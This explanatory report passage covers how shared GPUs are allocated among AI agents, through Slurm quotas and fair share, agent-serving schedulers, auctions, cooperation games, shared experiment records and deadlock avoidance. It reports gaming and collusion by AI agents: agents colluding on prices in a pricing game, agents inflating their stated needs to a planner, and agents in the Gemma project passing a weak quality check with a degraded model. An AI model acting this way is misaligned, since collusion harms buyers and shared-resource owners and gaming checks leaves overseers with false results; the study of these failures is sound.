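Amayuelas and colleagues also found that planners struggled to work out during the game which workers were good at which tasks. Telling them each worker's success rate raised the number of orders per dollar. A planner on a cluster would likewise need figures for each job's memory, running time and chance of crashing. A group that has exact costs for every pairing of worker and task doesn't need a language model to assign the tasks. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest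 total cost in time that grows with the cube of the number of tasks.

The kitchen task did not involve allocating GPUs. The closest test on compute is the simulated overnight budget, where having a team lead raised the score in every version tried. In both cases the central agent relied on what it was told, which gives users' agents a reason to exaggerate.

### Quotas, priorities and preemption

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that allocates machines in computing clusters. Administrators set the rules once, and it applies them to every request, regardless of the job's purpose.

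A quota can limit how many GPUs a group uses at one time or how many GPU-minutes it uses in total. *Resource Limits*, by Slurm's maintainer, SchedMD, says that a group that reaches the first limit has to wait before starting new jobs. When a group reaches the second, Slurm also kills its running GPU jobs.

Suppose a group has 40 GPU-hours left and two agents each submit a job that needs 30. By default both jobs start, and both stop two-thirds of the way through when the hours run out. A setting named "safe" starts a job only if the remaining allowance is enough to finish it, so one job finishes and the other waits.

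Agents can bypass a quota by accident. Slurm doesn't enforce a limit on one model of GPU when an agent requests "two GPUs" without naming a model. SchedMD provides a short script that rejects such requests.

Of the jobs allowed to run, Slurm usually starts those with the highest priority first. Priority is a weighted sum of factors between 0 and 1, such as time spent waiting, job size and the group's past use. In an example from SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, past use has a weight of 10,000, while waiting time and job size have weights of 1,000 each. Users can lower the priority of their own jobs, but only privileged users can raise it. Nadia's agent therefore could not mark its launch tests as urgent, although Omar's could give its routine tests a lower priority.

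A high-priority job still has to wait for a GPU that another job is using, unless administrators allow preemption, in which the scheduler stops a running job to make room for a more important one. In an example from SchedMD's *Preemption*, five small jobs are running on five machines when a 30-second job with higher priority arrives and needs three of the machines. Slurm suspends three of the small jobs, leaves the other two running, and resumes the three when the higher-priority job ends.

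A suspended job keeps its memory, so the new job has to fit in the memory that's left. Slurm can also cancel the running job or put it back in the queue, which frees the memory but loses any work the job hasn't saved. Administrators can guarantee a minimum running time before either happens, and a grace period between the warning and the stop. The default grace period is zero, which is poor for long training runs.

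### A fair-share calculation

Fair share moves groups up the queue if they have recently used less than their entitlement. It doesn't cut anyone off, since groups that have used more can still run jobs when the machine would otherwise be idle. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* compares groups by this ratio:

level fair share = share of the entitlement / share of recent use

Suppose a vision group and a robotics group are each entitled to half of an eight-GPU cluster.

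| Group | Entitlement | Recent use | Share of use | Level fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 50% | 900 GPU-hours | 75% | 0.67 |
| Robotics | 50% | 300 GPU-hours | 25% | 2.00 |

Slurm ranks every robotics user above every vision user. If each group has two users, the four receive fair-share factors of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With the weights above, the lower-ranked robotics user gets 7,500 points and the higher-ranked vision user gets 5,000. Waiting time and job size can add at most 2,000 points, too few to close the gap, so vision jobs run only on GPUs that robotics jobs leave free.

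The advantage is temporary. By default, past use loses half its weight every seven days. If robotics jobs keep all eight GPUs busy, they use 192 GPU-hours a day, and after t days the counted use is

vision: 900d

robotics: 300d + 192 × (7 / ln 2) × (1 − d)

where d = 2^(−t/7). The two are equal when d is about 0.76, which is after 2.7 days. Without the decay it would take 3.1.

A group can't improve its position by adding agents, because Slurm compares the groups before it compares their members. But by default Slurm measures use in processor time and doesn't count GPUs, so an agent that holds eight GPUs and one processor core is recorded as using only the core until the administrators give GPUs a billing weight.

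The calculation takes almost no compute and uses only records that the cluster already keeps, but those records don't show how much each job matters. If Omar had used less than Nadia the week before, fair share would put his routine tests ahead of her launch tests.

### Scheduling the agents' own model calls

A group that hosts its own models also has to share GPUs among the agents' model calls. While a model processes text, it keeps intermediate results, known as the KV cache, in GPU memory so that the next call doesn't repeat the work. The cache takes up memory even while the agent is waiting for a tool.

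Equal sharing at every moment can be slower than taking turns. Suppose one agent needs the whole GPU for 60 seconds and another needs it for 100. If they share it equally, they finish after 120 and 160 seconds. If the shorter job runs first, it finishes after 60 seconds and the longer one still finishes after 160.

*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scheduler that serves agents in the order they would finish under equal sharing. When two agents merged documents on one A100 GPU, this cut the average completion time from 210 seconds to 166 without delaying either. Across a wider mix of agents, the average completion time was 57.5% lower than with a scheduler that equalizes service. Only 8% of agents finished later, and their average delay was less than 10%.

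This method has to predict how much work each agent will need. Yang and colleagues measure the cost of a call by how much cache it occupies and for how long. For a call that reads p tokens and writes d tokens,

cost = pd + d²/2

A call that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 counts as 10.5 million units, and one that writes 2,000 counts as 22 million. A small neural network, trained on 100 past runs of each type of agent, predicts the total. Predicting from past runs suits agents that do similar work every day better than a research agent whose next step depends on the last result.

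*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Duru, a scheduler that avoids such predictions. Duru compares the service each agent was entitled to so far with the work it has completed. For example, an agent that needs 10 minutes alone on a GPU would take 40 minutes if it shared the GPU equally with three others. If it actually takes 60, its normalized slowdown is 60 / 40 = 1.5. Duru serves the agents with the highest slowdown first and can admit a badly delayed agent even when the memory allowance is full.

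Average speed can hide such delays. In a test with 100 agents, keeping the caches of agents waiting for tools reduced the median slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0. But the 99th percentile, which only one agent in a hundred exceeds, rose from 6.6 to 10.7 because some agents could not get any memory. Duru lowered the 99th percentile by an average of 44.4% across its tests, while its throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the comparison system's.

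Duru counts an agent and all the helpers it starts as one task, so an agent can't get a larger share by starting more helpers. But a user who starts ten separate agents still gets ten shares, so a cluster with competing users would also need a limit per user.

*Scepsy* (2026) instead divides GPUs among agent workflows so that the worst-served one does as well as possible. In *Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent LLM Workflows on Heterogeneous GPUs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forecast which models a workflow will need next, and shortened total completion time by up to 36.8%. Duru and *Justitia* ran on real GPUs, so they are more direct evidence than the kitchen, but they speed up the agents' thinking and do not decide which experiments should get a GPU.

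### Bidding for one GPU slot

An auction can account for how much each job matters without anyone ranking the jobs. Suppose one GPU is free for an hour, and the hour is worth 60 credits to agent A, 45 to B and 20 to C. In a second-price auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the hour is worth to them, A wins, pays 45 and is 15 credits better off.

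A's gain from different bids depends on the highest bid among its rivals:

| A's bid | Highest rival bid is 45 | Highest rival bid is 55 | Highest rival bid is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, the true value | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | −10 |

A's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding below 60 can only make A miss an hour it could have bought for less than 60, and bidding above 60 can only make it win an hour that costs more than 60. Bidding its true value of 60 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do, so A doesn't have to guess their bids.

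This argument applies only to a single slot. Rosa's build was useless without enough tokens for a whole stage. An agent bidding for such a job one slot at a time could win half of what it needs and be stuck with it.

A posted price avoids that problem because an agent can see the full cost before it buys anything. The group charges credits for tokens and raises the price until demand fits the supply. With the values assumed for the overnight example, a price of 0.20 credits per million tokens would produce demand for at least 266 million tokens. At 0.28, demand falls to 99 million, which covers all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's runs, the same plan that the ranking produced.

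Those values include the group's priorities, which the users' agents would not apply on their own. The group could get the same result by charging Nadia a third of the posted price and Viktor half. Someone would still have to decide that Nadia's work deserves a discount, but wouldn't have to judge each job.

### Collusion and other people's money

Honest bidding stops being the best policy when bidders cooperate. If B agrees to stay out of the auction, C's bid of 20 sets the price. A then saves 25 credits and can pass some of them to B. The hour still goes to the agent that values it most, but the low price understates demand for more GPUs. If A and B take turns winning instead, the hour sometimes goes to B, which values it 15 credits less than A does.

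Bids also stop being informative when agents have no reason to save credits. Suppose the credits expire at midnight, or the agents' instructions mention finishing the job but not saving credits. Then A, B and C should each bid as much as they can. Bids are informative only if credits are limited and worth keeping for later jobs.

Anthropic found in August 2026 that agents readily collude on prices. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers prefer the cheapest. Each agent had a wholesale cost of 10 and was supposed to maximize its own profit. In theory, undercutting should push the price down almost to 10. If everyone charges 14, for example, a seller that drops to 13.99 takes the whole market.

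When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic does not report how much they profited from this.

The game tests sellers rather than agents bidding for compute. Bidders would gain from keeping prices low, but they have the same reason to stop competing. A group that tries an auction should therefore keep bids sealed and avoid publishing who bid what. These steps may not prevent artificially low prices when all the bidders are copies of one model, since they might independently arrive at the same low bid.

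### Agreements that hold without goodwill

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own points. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games in every combination. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the table, 0% is the average payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

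| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation, full | Partners change, and each agent sees its partner's record and the records of earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, simple | Partners change, and each agent sees only its partner's record | 32% |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 59% |
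| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

These arrangements can work because agents can each get more compute when they all ask for less. When agents A and B shared eight GPUs, each got 48 GPU-hours a night if both asked for four GPUs, but only 36 if both asked for six. If only one asked for six, that agent got 72.

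Under repetition, suppose one greedy request makes both agents ask for six from then on, and another night follows with probability δ. Restraint pays if

48 / (1 − δ) ≥ 72 + 36δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. At the 80% used in *CoopEval*, an agent can expect 240 GPU-hours in total from restraint and 216 from greed.

A mediator could request four GPUs for each agent if both delegate to it, and six for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that refuses to delegate when the other does would then get at most 36 GPU-hours, compared with 48 if both delegate. A contract could replace the scheduler's penalty of 30 GPU-hours with a transfer of the same size to the agent that asked for four GPUs. An agent would still not benefit from asking for more, and the transfer would not reduce the group's total GPU-hours.

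Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the full version of reputation can all sustain cooperation among rational players. But the selfish outcome also remains stable under each of them, so adopting one does not guarantee cooperation. The margins of error are ±14 percentage points for repetition, ±8 for mediation and ±4 for contracts. The range for mediation overlaps both of the others, so its place between them is less certain than the advantage of all three over no arrangement.

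Agents can also benefit unequally, which an average doesn't show. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 56%, because payments can move points from one agent to another. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice, which on a shared cluster would leave its user with less GPU time.

Reputation did badly partly because the models seemed to respond oddly to a partner's record. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record. A laboratory whose members share a machine every night is closer to repeated play with the same partners, and may do better than a large cluster where partners keep changing.

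The models themselves wrote and voted on the contracts and mediator plans, and one good proposal was often enough. Older models had more trouble. GPT-4o often failed to delegate and reached only 24% under mediation. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, average payoffs under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to at least 99%.

None of these games involved GPUs, uncertain running times or jobs that crash. A real contract also needs a reliable record of who asked for what, and a platform that can collect payment. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agreements can help their members but harm everyone else. Two bidders could use the same kind of contract to keep the price of a GPU low and split the savings.

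### Matching the method to the team

Most groups don't have to pick one method. A cluster can use quotas and fair share between groups while a lead ranks the jobs within each group. An auction then adds little unless the groups disagree about urgency. This combination also has the most relevant evidence, since the research schedulers ran on GPUs and team leads improved a simulated compute budget. The cases for auctions and agreements rest on theory and on games, and neither the pricing game nor *CoopEval* tested GPU allocation.

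| Method | What it must know | How agents can cheat | Cost to run | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The state of every job and worker | Exaggerate their needs | A strong model for every action | A small team where extra output is valuable |
| Planner or lead | The value and size of each job | Exaggerate their needs | A strong model for occasional plans | A shared goal, or a person who can settle priorities |
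| Quotas and fair share | Entitlements and past use | Use resources that the records don't count | Very little computing, some setup | Many users who won't agree on what matters |
| Preemption | Which jobs outrank others | Label ordinary jobs as urgent, if they control the label | Interrupted work | Rare urgent jobs, and jobs that save their progress |
| Auction or internal price | Only bids or purchases | Collude, or spend credits they don't value | Accounts, credits and price setting | Competing users with limited credits that keep their value |
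| Repeated dealings | What the others did before | Be greedy when no further meeting is likely | Some wasted nights after a breach | A few users who share the machine regularly |
| Mediator or contract | What each agent requested | Propose terms that favour themselves | Negotiation and enforcement | No shared boss, but a platform that can enforce terms |

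## Recording and sharing experiments in a research team

Schedulers, auctions and contracts determine whose job gets a GPU, but they can't detect when a job repeats one that failed last week. Agents that share a goal and never conflict can still waste much of their hardware this way. The usual remedy is a shared record of experiments. The best-documented example is AutoScientists, a system from Harvard. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports tests of the system against a single agent.

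### How GPUs go to waste without a conflict

In one test, six agents each received the same program for training a small language model and worked without seeing what the others did. Five soon made the same first improvement by halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Gao and colleagues estimate that about a third of the 50 experiments were duplicates.

Failures are even easier to repeat, because there are more of them. In one full run, AutoScientists rejected 67 of its 75 experiments. If nobody records the rejected experiments, another agent can spend the same GPU time to learn the same thing.

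Chance is a less obvious source of waste. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines its random choices, so the best score may just be lucky. The four agents that Zhou and colleagues tested noticed this and evaluated 23 of their best models again. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average difference was only 0.4 points, but real improvements late in a project are often that small too.

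Agents can also waste hardware by pursuing the same idea. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another test, it asked each agent to create something impressive. Although the agents could message one another, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that simulates light).

### From discussion to a claimed experiment

AutoScientists usually has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments, and six experiment agents run them. A simple program wakes the agents in rotation. Each agent reads the shared files, does one round of work, saves the outcome and stops.

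The shared files contain the best program so far (the "champion"), a log of every experiment and a forum. The agents also divide into working groups, each with its own queue of proposals and register of dead ends. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The agents discuss the task on the forum. Each one suggests research directions, ranks them by likely effect, criticizes earlier posts and votes on whether to keep talking.
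2. Once a majority votes to stop, the analyst whose name comes last in the alphabet writes down the groups, with a direction and members for each. In one language-model run, the groups worked on architecture, training schedule and optimizer.
3. An analyst checks which settings nobody has varied and how much each kind of change has moved the score so far. It then proposes two experiments in different directions. At least one should be bold, such as a change of 10% or more in the number of parameters.
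4. Other agents can criticize a proposal before it uses any GPU time. If it falls within a range that the team has already rejected, the analyst has to explain what is different this time.
5. An experiment agent claims a proposal from its group's queue, and a version check keeps two agents from claiming the same one. The agent applies the change to the champion, trains the new program and logs the result, even if it failed.
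6. If the group stops making progress, for example with no improvement in ten experiments, an analyst reopens the discussion. The agents can then close, merge or split groups.

### Confirming small improvements

Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between runs of an identical program. AutoScientists accepts a change at once if it improves the score by more than 2σ. If the improvement is smaller, an agent trains the program again with a second seed, and the change becomes part of the champion only if both runs beat the old score. These repeated runs also provide the estimate of σ. If n pairs of runs differ by d₁, d₂ and so on, then

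σ = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / 2n)

Three pairs that differ by 0.0008, 0.0010 and 0.0012 give σ ≈ 0.0007, so any improvement of 0.0014 or less needs a second run.

This rule makes false improvements rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and the team knows the champion's true score. A change with no effect would beat the champion in half of single runs but pass the AutoScientists rule 26% of the time. A change that makes the program worse by σ would win 16% of single runs but pass only 3% of the time. The second run is most useful late in a search. In one search that accepted seven changes, four improved the score by about 0.001 or less.

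### Results against a single agent

Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which one agent repeatedly changes a training program, runs it and keeps what works. Both used the same language model. In the language-model tests, each experiment trained a model for five minutes on one H100, and the score was bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

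| Test | AutoScientists | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments needed to reach about 0.978 bits per byte | 34 | 65 |
| Further improvements to an already tuned program | 7 in 93 experiments | 0 in 100 experiments |
| Average leaderboard percentile on BioML-Bench, 24 biomedical tasks | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| Correlation with measured effects of mutations on virus binding, average of three runs | 0.838 | 0.809 |

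The first comparison is less decisive than it looks because it uses only one run of each system. Across three runs, AutoScientists finished at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, so one run had not reached 0.978 after 64 experiments. Autoresearch reached 0.9773 with 83 experiments, level with the team's best result.

The seven further improvements are harder to attribute to noise, since together they lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, more than six times σ. One of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting program, so there were six actual changes. The first changed the order of two operations inside the model, which the single agent never proposed in 100 attempts. But this comparison also had only one run on each side, and the starting program came from AutoScientists.

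On BioML-Bench, the team scored higher than the single agent on 15 tasks and lower on nine. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 31% of the time. Without three drug-discovery tasks, the team's average advantage shrinks from 8.3 percentile points to 0.2. One of the three tasks is to predict which molecules block hERG, a channel in heart cells. The benchmark result for that task comes from a run that scored 0.867, while three runs averaged 0.853.

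The virus-binding test is the most convincing of the four. Each system had three runs from the same starting program, and the team's worst run (0.834) beat the single agent's best (0.816).

### Which parts of the system help

Gao and colleagues removed one part at a time to find out what each contributes. Higher is better in the first three columns, and lower is better in the last.

| Version | hERG blocking | Cell communication | Protein binding in blood | Language model |
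|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| No analysts | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| No feedback between agents | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Predefined, fixed groups | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
| No feedback and no shared record | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

The full system scored best on every task, and the component whose removal hurt most varied by task. But each figure comes from a single run. On hERG, the isolated agents' score equals the full system's average over three runs, so the shared record may not have helped there.

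The evidence for regrouping is even weaker. A run that started with the groups AutoScientists had formed, but could not change them, reached 0.9794. The full system did better by 0.0017, but its own repeated runs differed by up to 0.0018.

The number of agents mattered less than their roles. One analyst and one experiment agent reached 0.9777 on the language-model task, the same score as nine agents, while 14 agents reached only 0.9821. On a protein task, two agents scored 0.874, nine scored 0.670 and 14 scored 0.506. Much of the benefit may come from keeping a record and having one agent think about what to try next. Gao and colleagues recommend using no more experiment agents than the hardware can keep busy, and the fewest analysts that still give good results. Duplicate proposals and rediscovered dead ends are signs that a team is too large.

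### Tokens and idle GPUs

The comparisons matched the number of experiments or the GPU time, but not tokens. Over the 24 BioML-Bench tasks, AutoScientists used about $3,985 of model calls and Autoresearch $910. Each system could use one H100 for four hours on most tasks and 16 hours on each of the four imaging tasks, or 144 GPU-hours in total. At the rental price Zhou and colleagues use, $3.49 an hour, GPU time adds about $500 to the cost of each system. A group could therefore run Autoresearch three times for less than one run of AutoScientists and keep the result that scored best on validation data, though nobody tested that option. AutoScientists makes more sense for a group that has plenty of tokens and a fixed allotment of GPU-hours.

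With one GPU per task, the six experiment agents had to run their GPU jobs one after another. BioML-Bench therefore shows whether discussion leads to better experiments, but not whether the team can keep a cluster busy. A separate test varied the number of GPUs in the language-model task:

| GPUs | Minutes per completed experiment | Share of GPU time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 52% |
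| 2 | 6.4 | 39% |
| 4 | 4.4 | 28% |

The last column divides five minutes of training by the GPU-minutes available for each experiment. Four GPUs made the team only 2.2 times as fast because the agents' thinking and file handling took as long as before. Gao and colleagues suggest starting the next experiment on each GPU as soon as it is free.

GPUs were idle far less in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Four agents spent 104 hours training a 4-billion-parameter model, and jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours. GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents less than 1% of the time. A typical reinforcement-learning job lasted 1.6 hours, which left the agents plenty of time to think. But the GPUs were computing only about 75% of the time, partly because of slow start-ups and jobs waiting for their longest answer to finish.

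### The Gemma collaboration

AutoScientists has one owner, who can give every agent the same instructions and hardware. In June 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, ran a much more open project with Google's Gemma team. Over six days, more than 100 agents from around the world tried to make Gemma 4 E4B, a small language model, generate text faster. They exchanged over 1,300 messages and submitted almost 500 solutions.

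Each agent had its own storage, where it could write or delete anything. The shared storage held the instructions, message board, results and useful files. Agents could read all of it, but they could add to it only through a server that accepted certain requests, such as posting a message or copying in a file. This restriction kept a careless or malicious agent from deleting everyone's work or rewriting the instructions. It also kept the shared storage to 97 megabytes, while some agents kept up to 100 gigabytes in their own storage.

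The message board let agents divide the work according to who had GPUs. Agents without GPUs could look for ideas and debug code, while those with GPUs ran and monitored the experiments. Agents tagged others working on related problems, and tags on each submission showed which earlier submissions it built on.

The fastest submission raised the speed from about 100 tokens per second to 492, but it removed layers and part of the vocabulary from the model. It scored 40 points lower on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and 15 points lower on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The original quality check measured only how well the model predicted a set of reference texts, and agents had found ways to pass it with a worse model. Some agents objected on the board, asked for stricter tests and made only changes that preserved the model's quality. Their fastest version reached 315 tokens per second.

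The project had no comparison group of agents working separately, so it doesn't show how much sharing contributed. But it shows that a shared leaderboard can spread a bad shortcut as quickly as a good idea. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar problem in automated research, in which agents keep making the kinds of edit that reliably improve the score, even if the system itself gets no better.

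### Why agents settle on the same ideas

The Gemma agents quickly concentrated on a few approaches and avoided others, such as writing their own methods for compressing the model's numbers. The message board may have made this worse, because each newcomer read the early ideas first and posted similar ones.

A shared record can't fully explain why agents make the same choices. In the AutoScientists test, five of the six isolated agents started with the same change, even though they had no shared record. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, all four agents chose the same collection of reasoning examples within an hour, before they had written one another any notes. That collection supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in their first training mixtures. The agents looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets.

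Hiding results would also remove the benefits of sharing. For the first 15.8 hours, those four agents read some of one another's files but exchanged no models. Then they learned that the final result would be the team's best model, and one agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined the work of several agents.

It is hard to know when a team has settled too early. One of the four agents later trained a new line of models on different data, but these scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62, and the agent soon dropped them. The agents never compared two data sources under equal conditions, so the first choice may have been better, or it may have scored higher only because more work had gone into it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) measured the variety of ideas in ten teams. Most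 settled on a single type of method part-way through, but about a fifth of the final score came after that point, so refining one idea can still be worthwhile.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) gives a reason to keep some agents apart. Separate runs of the same model on the same task each stayed near one family of solutions and levelled off at very different scores, so keeping the best of several runs can help. The AutoScientists rules on bold and varied proposals are meant to counter this narrow searching within a team, but no experiment tested those rules separately.

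### How research teams assign GPUs

The simplest arrangement gives each agent its own hardware, as Zhou and colleagues did. AutoScientists can assign one GPU to each experiment agent. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), the number of GPUs grows with the number of agents leading a line of research. Each of these agents gets 24 GPUs for ordinary fine-tuning, including eight to train a model and eight to choose among its saved versions. The compute budget must also cover testing, which took 22% of the available GPU time in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

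Other teams, such as LinkedIn's, keep their GPUs in a common pool. Ray and colleagues report that a task there holds no GPUs while it waits for a human decision. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* starts a new eight-GPU machine for each large trial and gives every specialist agent a priority on the cluster. For a smaller task with very short runs, it keeps one machine running to avoid the start-up time. A common pool suits experiments of different lengths, while fixed hardware is easier to manage when every agent always has something to run.

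A queue can also filter out duplicate experiments before they reach a GPU. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), a scheduler compares each proposal's non-numerical settings with those of earlier proposals. It treats two proposals as duplicates if they share more than 90% of the distinct settings found across both. For example, if two proposals have 20 such settings each and differ in one, they share 19 of 21, or 90.5%, so the filter blocks the later one. If they differ in two, they share 18 of 22, or 82%, and both run. The filter needs an exception for deliberate repeats, or it will block a rerun with a new random seed. It also misses duplicates that test the same idea with different settings.

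### What to record for each experiment

A good record of an experiment begins before the experiment runs. *AgentJet* (2026) describes a system in which a lead agent writes a plan for each experiment and a worker carries it out. The plan states the purpose, hypothesis, what stays constant, where the code is and the expected outcome. It also names a results folder, which the worker must fill in even if the experiment fails permanently.

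The record should also include when a failed change is worth retrying. In one AutoScientists run, widening a particular layer of the language model from four to five times the model's base width made the score worse. In the run without analysts, the same widening improved the score after other settings had changed. An entry that read "five is too wide" would have been misleading without the program's other settings.

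The following entry is invented. A team is training a small model to answer math questions, and the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | 47, near miss |
| Question | Does a larger share of worked solutions in the training data raise the score? |
| Starting point | Champion 12, which averaged 61.5 over three runs |
| Exact change | Raise the share from 20% to 40% and keep the total amount of text the same |
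| Prediction | A gain of 1 point |
| Decision rule | Accept a gain above 0.8; repeat a smaller gain with a second seed |
| Related entries | 31, in which a share of 60% lost 1.1 points |
| Objection and reply | The first draft added text, which would have tested two changes at once; the proposer now replaces text instead |
| Claimed by | Experiment agent 3, at 14:05 |
| GPU time | Expected: 12 GPU-hours per run; used: 24 |
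| Files | Code version, data version, seeds, logs and both trained models |
| Results | 62.1 with the first seed, 61.2 with the second |
| Decision | Keep champion 12 |
| Conclusion | A gain of 1 point is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible |
| Reopen if | The model's size or the source of the solutions changes |

The first run gained 0.6 points, which is less than 2σ, so the agent repeated it. The second run lost 0.3 points, so the change failed the rule. The two runs average a gain of 0.15 points with a standard error of about 0.37, so the predicted gain of 1 point is more than two standard errors away. The entry therefore lists the change as a near miss instead of a dead end. A later proposal for 35% would still be reasonable, but it should plan for more than two runs, since an effect that small is hard to distinguish from noise.

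## Preventing deadlocks, floods of requests and stale information

A shared record shows agents what their teammates have tried, but not what they are about to do. When several agents act on the same information at the same time, they can block one another even if each makes a sensible choice.

### Why copies of one model collide

The tendency that makes research agents settle on the same ideas also makes them choose the same move at the same time. Anthropic had copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all betray. Although the agents could talk to one another, they settled on one strategy and all betrayed at the same time.

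The same thing happens with ordinary commands. At the software company Cursor, hundreds of agents worked together on a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes many agents running the same file-restoring command at once and slowing one another down. When the system required error-free code before every change, many agents tried to fix the same small mistake and got in one another's way.

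Anthropic expects agents with different histories and models to vary more, so the greatest risk comes from a batch of identical agents that one script starts at the same second, a common way to run experiments.

### Five jobs that each need two GPUs

In a deadlock, each agent holds something another needs while waiting for something another holds, so none can proceed. The standard example is Edsger Dijkstra's dining-philosophers problem from 1965, in which philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat.

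Suppose five agents share five GPUs. Agent 1 needs GPUs 1 and 2, agent 2 needs GPUs 2 and 3, and so on to agent 5, which needs GPUs 5 and 1. Each agent claims one GPU per turn and keeps it until its job finishes.

1. All five agents see that every GPU is free.
2. Each agent claims the first GPU on its list, so agent 1 takes GPU 1, agent 2 takes GPU 2, and so on.
3. Agent 1 now needs GPU 2, but agent 2 has it. Agent 2 needs GPU 3, but agent 3 has it. Agent 5 needs GPU 1, which agent 1 has.
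4. Everyone waits for the next agent and nobody lets go.

All five GPUs sit idle, although two jobs could have run at once. If each agent tossed a coin to decide which of its two GPUs to claim first, this would happen on the first turn only if all five chose the same side:

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

If each agent randomly chooses whether to reach first for the GPU on its left or its right, the chance that they all choose the same side is 1/4 for three agents and 1/512 for ten. Otherwise, at least two neighbours reach for the same GPU, which leaves another one free. An agent may then be able to get both GPUs it needs, though a deadlock can still form on a later turn. These odds don't hold for agents that all reason alike, because their choices aren't independent.

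### How language models do at the table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the original puzzle to language models. Their February version tested three models, and a revision added two more and a player that moves at random. Each agent sees only its own forks and can grab one, release what it holds, or wait. In simultaneous mode all agents choose at once, while in sequential mode they choose one at a time and see the result of earlier moves. These are the deadlock rates with five agents:

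| Model | Simultaneous | Simultaneous, with messages | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 87% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | – | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs. Random moves did clearly better than four of the five models in simultaneous mode, but the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

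Taking turns solved the problem for three models. When Claude's and Grok's agents failed while taking turns, they mostly ran out of time rather than getting stuck in a circle, each waiting for the next. Claude's agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and in the failed runs no agent held two forks or put one down.

Messages helped little because they arrived one step late, after the sender had already moved. GPT-5.2's agents also did what they had announced only 29% of the time. Several rounds of discussion before anyone moved worked much better. With three rounds, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0%, but this took four to five times as many model calls. Letting agents remember earlier turns made no detectable difference.

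In one transcript, three GPT-5.2 agents each decided that a consistent order would prevent deadlock, so each took the fork on its right. This failed because the fork on the right was a different one for each agent. For an order to prevent deadlock, the resources have to be numbered and every agent has to take them in that order.

In the GPU example, suppose each agent must claim the lower-numbered of its two GPUs first. Agents 1 to 4 take GPUs 1 to 4. Agent 5 also needs GPU 1 first, so it waits without holding a GPU. GPU 5 is still free, so agent 4 takes it, runs its job and releases both, and then agent 3 can take GPU 4. A circle of waiting agents can't form, because any agent that holds a GPU is waiting for one with a higher number, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round a circle.

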